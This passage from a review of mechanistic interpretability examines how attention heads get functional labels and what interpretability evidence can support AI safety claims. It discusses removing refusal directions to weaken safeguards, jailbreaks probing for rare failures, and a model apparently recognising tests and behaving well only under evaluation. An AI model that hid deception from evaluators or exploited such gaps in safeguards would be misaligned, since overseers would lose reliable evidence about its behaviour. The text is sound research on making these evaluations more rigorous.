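A researcher can test whether a label is too broad by repeating the swap on sentences that share the property but look different. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka did this for filler-gap dependencies. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" (the filler) is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. If "that" replaces "who", the verb still needs an object, such as "her". Patching between the two sentences shows which components affect whether the model predicts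 a full stop or "her".

Kumon and Yanaka used seven constructions, including pairs such as "It was the man that the boss scared" and "It was clear that the boss scared". In Pythia 1B, the same three heads (7.5, 7.6 and 9.2) stood out across the constructions. Control sentences about capital cities showed a different pattern, so the heads don't simply carry information of any kind over a distance. The results also held for sentences with an entirely different vocabulary, but a single direction that they fitted by optimisation often failed on those sentences.

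They found no such shared mechanism for negative polarity items, words like "any" and "ever" that usually need a negation, a question or something similar. The components with the largest effects differed across the eight constructions. A researcher who had tested only "No patient" against "The patient" might have given a head the overly broad label "licenses polarity items".

The filler-gap label may be too narrow. When Kumon and Yanaka amplified the three heads, accuracy on BLiMP's filler-gap sets improved or stayed the same, as expected. Accuracy also rose on several other kinds of grammar, including reflexive pronouns and quantifiers. The gains in subject-verb agreement all came from sentences with a distracting noun between subject and verb. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may deal with hierarchical sentence structure in general. That suggestion is less certain than the patching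 result, because heads may behave differently when amplified. Accuracy also improved on polarity items, for which patching had found no shared mechanism.

For subject-verb agreement, the evidence depends partly on what the test measures. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports an agreement circuit that works across templates, on natural sentences and with 36 new pairs of verb forms. Activations copied from one template into another mostly worked about as well as those copied within a template, although activations from the simplest template didn't transfer well to the others. The circuit also kept working after most changes to the sentence, but not when an extra adverb came before the verb. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* seems to contradict these results, since it finds little overlap between GPT-2 small's agreement circuits for different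 templates. Both can be right, because one set of components may be enough to control agreement across templates even if the connections that matter most differ from template to template.

### Finding heads without prompt pairs

Some methods avoid the dependence on prompt pairs altogether. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate. They leave the model's weights alone and adjust all the gates together so that the model predicts the text in a data set as well as possible. They do this twice, once with a slight pressure to open the gates and once with a slight pressure to close them:

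| Type of head | Gate under pressure to open | Gate under pressure to close |
|---|---|---|
| Helps with the task | Open | Open |
| Interferes with the task | Closed | Closed |
| Irrelevant to the task | Open | Closed |

This method works on material such as varied mathematics problems, for which matched pairs would be hard to write. Nam and colleagues applied it to four Llama 3 models and ran each fit ten times from different random starting points. For syntax tasks, 68 to 73 per cent of heads counted as helpful in at least one fit, but no more than 1.5 per cent did in all ten. They conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

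Counting as helpful in all ten fits is a strict standard, however. If a head had an independent 70 per cent chance of counting as helpful in each fit, the chance of it doing so in all ten would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. Every head is also fully active in an ordinary run, so the variation shows what heads can do in altered versions of the model, not that their roles change from one ordinary input to the next.

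The gates show that a head matters for a task but not what it computes, so they can't supply a functional label. To separate parts of a task, Nam and colleagues had to bring back a contrast. Using five word-based tasks, they fitted the gates so that the model could still follow written instructions but could no longer infer a task from examples. On a sixth task, accuracy with examples fell to zero, while accuracy with instructions usually stayed well above zero. When the sixth task was turning singular nouns into plurals, though, accuracy with instructions also dropped, from 98 to 21 per cent. The heads for understanding a task may therefore overlap with those for carrying it out.

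### Scoring a written label

If a label is precise enough, a researcher can use it to predict when a component will be active and check the predictions on random text. The result depends heavily on how the researcher scores the predictions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active only for the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet".

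| Label | Recall: share of active pictures that fit the label | Precision: share of pictures fitting the label that are active | Overlap: pictures that are both, divided by pictures that are either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is calculated only from the pictures that activate the neuron, so "animal" gets a perfect score. Precision is calculated only from the pictures that fit the label, so "dog" and "cat" get perfect scores too. Of the three measures, only overlap ranks "pet" above all the other labels.

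Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. They took the correct label for a neuron and either removed half of the inputs that fit it, making it too narrow, or added an equal number of random inputs, making it too broad. A sound metric should score the altered label lower. To pass, a metric had to do this for more than 90 per cent of neurons in both tests. Only 5 of 18 metrics passed, including the overlap and the ordinary correlation between label and activation.

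Most of the failures occur because many neurons are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs, and someone widens its label to cover 20 inputs, including those 10. The overlap falls from 1 to 0.5, but accuracy falls only from 100 to 99.9 per cent, because both labels correctly exclude the other 9,980 inputs.

Even a good metric can fail if the test inputs are badly chosen. A common shortcut is to take half the test inputs from those that activate the neuron most and choose the other half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. If a label is wrongly broadened to cover an extra 0.1 per cent of inputs, the chance that 25 random inputs include any of the extra ones is about 2.5 per cent (1 − 0.999²⁵), so the test will usually miss the error. With this shortcut, correlation detected the broader label for only 60 per cent of neurons, compared with more than 99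 per cent when all the inputs were chosen at random.

These tests cover only components whose activation is a single number, which excludes attention heads, but the experiments on heads have the same gaps. Every prompt in a template experiment fits the label, so the experiment leaves precision untested and can't reveal that a label is too narrow. Wang and colleagues' sentences, for example, could not have shown that head 10.7 also suppresses "love". Reading the passages where a head is most active leaves recall untested, so it can miss that a label is too broad. The line width head's strong examples didn't include the years from 1987 to 1999, and their absence was easy to overlook.

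Haklay and colleagues propose testing whether heads that share a label do the same job by swapping their weights. If they do, the model's output should hardly change. In five tasks from earlier papers, heads with the same published label were only modestly more interchangeable than randomly grouped heads. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean tighter groups, the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. The test prompts came from the original tasks, so the result doesn't show whether the heads would also be interchangeable on other text.

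### Whether a limited label is enough

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by limiting the label to the prompts used. "On these 15 templates, head 10.7 lowers the score of the right name" was true before the discovery of copy suppression and is still true. Someone who wants to know how GPT-2 small completes such sentences may not need more than that.

Limited findings can also be useful outside their original setting. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) describes circuits found on sums written in digits. When a model didn't use its digit circuit on a sum written in words, it almost always got the sum wrong. When it did use the circuit, the answer was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The researchers could predict the failures without a label that covered both formats, but they had to measure the circuit on the new format.

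People tend to leave out these limits when they use the label. "Previous token head" is easier to remember than "head that attends to the previous token on indirect object sentences", and a later reader may take the short version as a description of the head in general. The limits can also be hard to state. "Sentences with a subject and a verb" would have seemed a reasonable description of where the agreement circuit works, but adding an adverb showed that it was too broad.

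A limited label is also not enough for someone who plans to change the model. An engineer who disables the line width head to alter where lines break will also affect how the model processes "1776" and "interpretability". The label "line width" is accurate on its own task but doesn't cover these side effects, so the engineer has to run the altered model on ordinary text to find them.

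## Attention patterns and interventions as evidence for safety claims

Researchers often look at a head's attention pattern before they intervene on the head. The pattern shows only where the head reads from, but a functional label usually also describes what the head copies and what the copying achieves.

A position's contribution to a head's output depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on the first token of a text and 0.1 on "keys". At full weight, the first token would add 0.1 to the logit difference and "keys" would add 3. The actual contributions are 0.08 and 0.3, so "keys" contributes almost four times as much with an eighth of the attention. Later layers may also not use what the head writes, or may cancel it. The vector at a position can also contain information that earlier heads stored there, as when a head in Claude 3.5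 Haiku attended to the word "a" because the vector there carried information about Zambia.

A very low attention weight is more informative. If a head gives a position a weight of 0.001, it can copy almost nothing directly from that position unless the value vector is huge. The same information may still reach the head through another position.

### The 2019 dispute

In 2019, researchers argued about whether attention explains a model's predictions. Most of their experiments used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and the model used that average to classify the text. Many papers presented the words with the highest weights as the reason for the classification.

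Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested two consequences of this view: attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They compared the weights with how much the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input, and with how much it changes when the word is left out. On film reviews, the average rank correlations were about 0.37 and 0.30, respectively, where 1 means the same ranking. For a simpler model that processed each word separately, the correlation with the first measure was about 0.65.

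They then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. They often succeeded. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste", but attending to "was" gave practically the same output. An exception was recognising diabetes from hospital notes. When the model predicted diabetes, changing its attention usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

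Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM caused the mismatch. Its vector for "was" can contain information about surrounding words, including "waste", so reading from either position may give the model what it needs. Transformers also mix information between positions, and they do so in every layer.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the rest, and checked whether the model's decision changed. They did the same with a randomly chosen weight. If attention identifies the important words, removing the largest weight should often change the decision in cases where removing the random one does not, and the reverse should almost never happen. They describe the results for single weights as tentatively positive, but in many cases neither removal changed the decision.

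Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new attention weights separately for each text, without asking whether any trained model would produce them. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and the prediction is a single number, so many combinations of weights will give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a second model to match the first one's predictions while attending differently. This worked on some tasks, although the difference in attention was usually smaller than Jain and Wallace had found.

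They also tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simple network that sees each word in isolation and supplied it with attention weights from different sources. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, with 1 being perfect:

| Source of the weights | Film reviews | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for all words | 0.863 | 0.404 |
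| The simple network itself | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| The original model | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| The second model, trained to attend differently | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The simple network did better with the original model's weights than with weights it learned itself. On film reviews, it did worse with the second model's weights than with equal weights, so the second model's weights were a worse guide than the original ones to which words matter. On another medical task, however, they did as well as the original ones.

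Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish between **plausible** explanations, which make sense to people, and **faithful** ones, which describe how the model reached its prediction. An explanation that highlights "waste" in a negative review is plausible whether or not the model relied on that word. Their experiments show that trained attention contains information about which words matter, but also confirm that a model can reach the same predictions with different attention. A label for what a component does has to be faithful, and a plausible attention pattern is only weak evidence that it is.

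### Testing heads chosen by their attention

Recent studies compare attention with the effects of interventions more directly. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a transformer trained on a number-theory task. Input positions 11 and 13 received the most attention, but position 31 had the largest effect in patching experiments. Its attention weight was below 0.01 in the head reported alongside the patching results. Position 13 had the second-largest effect, and position 11 was not in the top ten. Attention correctly suggested that prime-numbered positions matter, but was a poor guide to which ones.

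*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of heads that had very different effects, although the evidence for each looked similar. The researchers trained small transformers on transcripts of speech to children, with descriptions of what was happening around the speakers. Each word had one token for the descriptions and an unrelated token for speech. The models learned to expect the spoken word "book" after a description that mentioned a book.

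To find the heads responsible, the researchers used saliency, which multiplies each attention weight by how strongly the model's loss responds to it. They called a head a "gather" head if at least 30 per cent of its saliency involved information flowing into the described word from earlier tokens. An "aggregate" head had at least 30 per cent flowing from the described word to the position just before the spoken word. They then set each group's output to zero and measured surprisal, the negative log-probability of the right word. The results after 20,000 training steps were:

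| Heads set to zero | Surprisal | Same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.77 | |
| Gather heads | 4.69 | 4.79 |
| Aggregate heads | 5.62 | 4.76 |

Removing the aggregate heads made the right word much less likely, while removing the gather heads slightly improved the prediction. The researchers suggest that the gather heads had little to do in such short prompts and may still matter for longer descriptions. But saliency alone would have supported a two-step account in which the model needed both groups.

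The random control mattered more when images replaced the written descriptions. Late in training, removing heads that met a 70 per cent threshold raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, but removing random heads also raised it, to 8.11. About a third of the increase therefore came from the general damage of removing so many heads.

Attention was a better guide in a study of syntax. In *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose strongest attention links grammatically related words. In "He sat on the chair", "sat" is directly related to "chair", and "chair" to "on", so there is a two-step path from "sat" to "on". They ranked the heads by how often each connected such pairs and took the top 10 per cent for each relation.

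To test these heads, the researchers flattened their attention, spreading it evenly over the earlier tokens. They left the weight on the first token unchanged, because language models often give that token a large weight whatever it is (an **attention sink**). Flattening tests whether it matters where a head reads from, while removing the head would also remove everything it copies.

In GPT-2 XL, flattening the heads for the direct relation lowered accuracy on BLiMP, the grammar benchmark, by 1.35 percentage points, and flattening those for the two-step path lowered it by 4.81 points. Flattening both sets together lowered it by 7.11 points, more than flattening the same number of random heads did. For loosely attached clauses, as in "Just go here, it's simply amazing", flattening the heads had no more effect than flattening random ones. Attention had also matched this relation poorly.

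These results support the claim that the selected heads (ten per cent of the total, or 120 in GPT-2 XL) matter as a group, but not that each one handles a grammatical relation. Flattening the heads for the two-step path also lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by 25.17 points, much more than on the grammar test. The two scores aren't directly comparable, since guessing gives 50 per cent on BLiMP and almost nothing on LAMBADA, but the heads clearly affect more than grammaticality. Some of the match with syntax came from words being next to each other. For one two-step path, the best head's score in GPT-2 XL fell from 0.764 to 0.373 when adjacent words were excluded.

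### Why a head attends where it does

Other researchers treat the attention pattern as something to explain. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, look for the smallest set of earlier components without which a head would not have attended to a given token. They start from the scores before the softmax turns them into weights, and calculate:

relative attention = score of the token − average score of the other tokens

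If a token scores 6 and the others score 1, 2 and 3, its relative attention is 4. The vector at each position is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so this number can be divided among those components. For example, one earlier head might account for 3 of the 4 points. Franco and Crovella also split the head's query and key matrices into separate directions, and find that a few directions usually account for most of the score. Changing the signals along these directions changes the model's performance on the task, so the signals have a causal effect as well as describing the attention pattern.

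The method works on one prompt at a time, so it avoids confounds between paired prompts, but its results may not hold for other prompts. A follow-up, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), reports cleaner circuits and signals that often have a short description in words.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention scores in terms of features (directions in a model's activations). If the vector at the position where the head is reading is a sum of parts **x**, and the vector at the earlier position is a sum of parts **y**, the score is a sum over all pairs:

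score = Σ **x***ₐ* *W* **y***_b*, summed over all *a* and *b*

Here *W* combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is one pair of features' contribution to the score. The sums also include a bias and a remainder that the features don't capture.

One example from Kamath and colleagues is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". An earlier analysis had found that the model copied "Sally" from its first occurrence, but not why it attended there. With their new method, they found that earlier heads had marked this position as the name of an aunt or uncle, and that later heads attended to it because of that mark. They then weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" feature, but only where it affected the later heads' attention. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

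They also studied a question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The heads that moved the letter to the answer attended to features marking an option as correct. Weakening these features on option B and adding them to another option shifted the model's answer. This is stronger evidence than the attention pattern because it identifies and tests the cause of the pattern.

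The method still has limits. The softmax makes positions compete for attention, so a head may attend to one position because something lowers another's score. Researchers have to find such cases by hand. In the "Aunt Sally" example, they had to change 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. When they kept the other heads' attention fixed, changing fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that other heads usually compensate. Kamath and colleagues label heads by their role in the prompt studied and don't expect these labels to describe the heads in general.

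### Attention as a cheap first step

Inspecting attention patterns takes less compute than intervening on heads. A single run of GPT-2 small produces the patterns of all 144 heads, while patching each head separately takes 144 more runs for every pair of prompts. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recommends using attention to form hypotheses and interventions to test them.

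*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) looked for attention heads that support refusal, which is when a model declines a harmful request. The models can write out their reasoning before answering or leave that section empty. The study first selected heads that attended strongly to the empty section on harmful requests, then intervened on them. The interventions changed a classifier's refusal score, which supports the idea that these heads help the model refuse. However, the score can change without the answer changing, so testing whether the heads support refusal also requires counting actual refusals.

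Choosing heads by their attention patterns can also miss important ones. A head that reads from an unremarkable position may matter because of what earlier heads stored there. Missing some heads is acceptable when the aim is to find some that contribute to refusal, but not when it is to find all of them.

### What evidence about refusal supports

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate Pearl's three levels:

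| Evidence | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal is decodable from that layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works against new jailbreaks |
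| On one harmful request that the model answered, a changed activation would have led to refusal | The change would have caused refusal in that run | Whether it would do so on other requests |

Even a classifier that perfectly predicts refusal from a model's activations doesn't show that those activations cause the refusal. An earlier layer could encode something, such as whether a request mentions a weapon, that affects both.

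How much these limits matter depends on the use. A company that wants to detect harmful requests may only need a classifier that works on the requests it receives. To claim that a safeguard will hold against new jailbreaks, the company needs evidence about the mechanism and how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

### How harmful and harmless prompts differ

Researchers often find a direction for refusal or harm by averaging a model's activations on harmful prompts and subtracting the average on harmless ones. This is a minimal-pair contrast between two sets of prompts, which are usually matched much more loosely than a single pair. The harmful prompts may be longer, contain more alarming words, or mostly concern crime while the harmless ones ask about cooking or travel. The direction could represent any of these differences.

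The following invented prompts would help to separate them:

| Prompt | Harmful request | About burglary | Alarming word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How can I break into my neighbour's house?" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "My neighbour is away. How can I get in and take the television?" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "What does home insurance cover after a burglary?" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "How do I kill a frozen program?" | No | No | Yes |
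| "How do I bake bread?" | No | No | No |

A direction for harm should respond only to the first two prompts. A direction for burglary should also respond to the insurance question, and one for alarming words should respond to the frozen program but not to the request about the television. Researchers can control for length by writing a short and a long version of each prompt. If a simple classifier can separate the two collections by words and length alone, the direction may reflect only those features.

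Harm and refusal are also hard to tell apart, since a well-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models represent the two along different directions. To separate them, a researcher needs harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful ones that it answers.

Adding the direction to harmless prompts and counting refusals can't show whether it represents harm or simply triggers refusal, because either kind of direction should make the model refuse harmless requests. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), adding a "harm direction" at the best setting raised refusal of harmful requests to 83 per cent, but the model then also refused 40 per cent of harmless ones. Those extra refusals make the direction less useful for controlling the model, but they don't show that its label is wrong. A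 better test is to add the direction and ask the model whether the request is harmful. If the direction represents harm, the model's judgement should change as well as its willingness to answer.

### Controls in studies of refusal

*Risk and Refusal* (2026) studies how two small open models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. These disclosures are not harmful instructions, but the models refuse to engage with some of them. The paper first checks each model's refusal direction on held-out harmful and harmless instructions, then tests whether changing the activations along that direction affects responses to the disclosures. The second step tests whether the label "refusal" applies outside the contrast between harmful and harmless instructions used to find the direction.

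The study compares each change with one of the same size in a random direction, since any large change might disrupt a model's answers. It includes every disclosure that the model originally refused and, where possible, the same number that it engaged with. For Phi-4-mini, the three sets contain 646, 626 and 138 disclosures. The study also generates new responses without the intervention under identical settings, because the original refusals helped to select the examples. If responses vary from run to run, the model will engage with some of the refused disclosures on a second attempt even without the intervention, and a comparison with the original responses would count this as an effect of the intervention.

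Counting refusals can be misleading. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested changes to a refusal direction on 40 harmful prompts. In a Llama model, removing the direction lowered the rate of unsafe answers, but 9 of the 40 outputs were repetitive or off-topic, compared with 1 before. A model that produces nonsense gives fewer harmful answers, so a researcher needs to measure whether outputs are still coherent before interpreting the safety score.

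Papers also differ in how strongly they word their conclusions. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) removed a "harm direction" on 200 prompts that the model normally refused, and the model refused substantially less often. The paper describes the direction as "a causal locus at which the model's safety behavior is determined". The experiment supports the claim that the direction affects refusal on such prompts. "Determined" would mean that nothing else has an important influence, and showing that would require testing for other routes. *How Alignment Routes* more carefully claims to locate one place in a circuit where researchers can intervene, not the origin of refusal in general.

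### Why safety claims need more than an average effect

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review mechanistic interpretability for AI safety in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the critical failures that behavioural tests handle poorly. One reason is that an average effect can support a functional label but give a developer little information about the cases that matter most for safety.

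If a head is needed for refusing 98 of 100 kinds of harmful request, disabling it will have almost the same average effect as disabling a head needed for all 100. The two exceptions make little difference to the label "contributes to refusal". But a safeguard that relies on the first head would let both kinds of request through, and people who want to misuse the model will look for them.

Testing random prompts is a slow way to rule out rare failures. If a safeguard works on all *n* independent test prompts, the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably possible, with 95 per cent confidence, is about:

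maximum failure rate ≈ 3 / *n*

After 1,000 successful tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. This calculation assumes that future requests resemble the test prompts. It doesn't limit the failure rate for jailbreaks, because attackers search for inputs that the tests missed.

Missing a backup route is also more serious in safety work. Researchers who want to know whether a head contributes to deception can accept that another head sometimes takes over. But if a developer disables the head and reports that the model can no longer deceive, the backup makes the report false. The developer has to test the altered model, including on prompts that weren't used to find the head, and look for components that became more important after the change.

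Disagreements between studies also matter more when someone has to act on the results. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study concluded that both were partly right but that their methods made direct comparison impossible. Someone deciding whether to use a model in medicine could have relied on either paper without knowing that its explanation was incomplete. Lan and colleagues recommend patching with several sets of prompts and reporting how the results vary.

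The hardest claim to support is that a model has *no* component for some harmful behaviour. One successful intervention can show that a component contributes to deception, but a failure to find one may only mean that the search was poor. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model contains such a component. The search would find it with probability *d* if it exists, and never raises a false alarm. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that the component exists is:

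P(exists | not found) = 0.3(1 − *d*) / [0.3(1 − *d*) + 0.7]

If *d* is 0.8, the chance falls from 30% to about 8%. If *d* is 0.2, it falls only to about 26%, so the search provides little reassurance.

Researchers can estimate *d* by training some models to have the behaviour and checking how often the search finds the responsible components. This estimate may be too high if deliberately trained behaviour is easier to find than behaviour that emerges on its own. The search prompts also have to trigger the behaviour. A model that recognises it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did, may behave well on every prompt, and the component may then have the same activation on both prompts of each pair.
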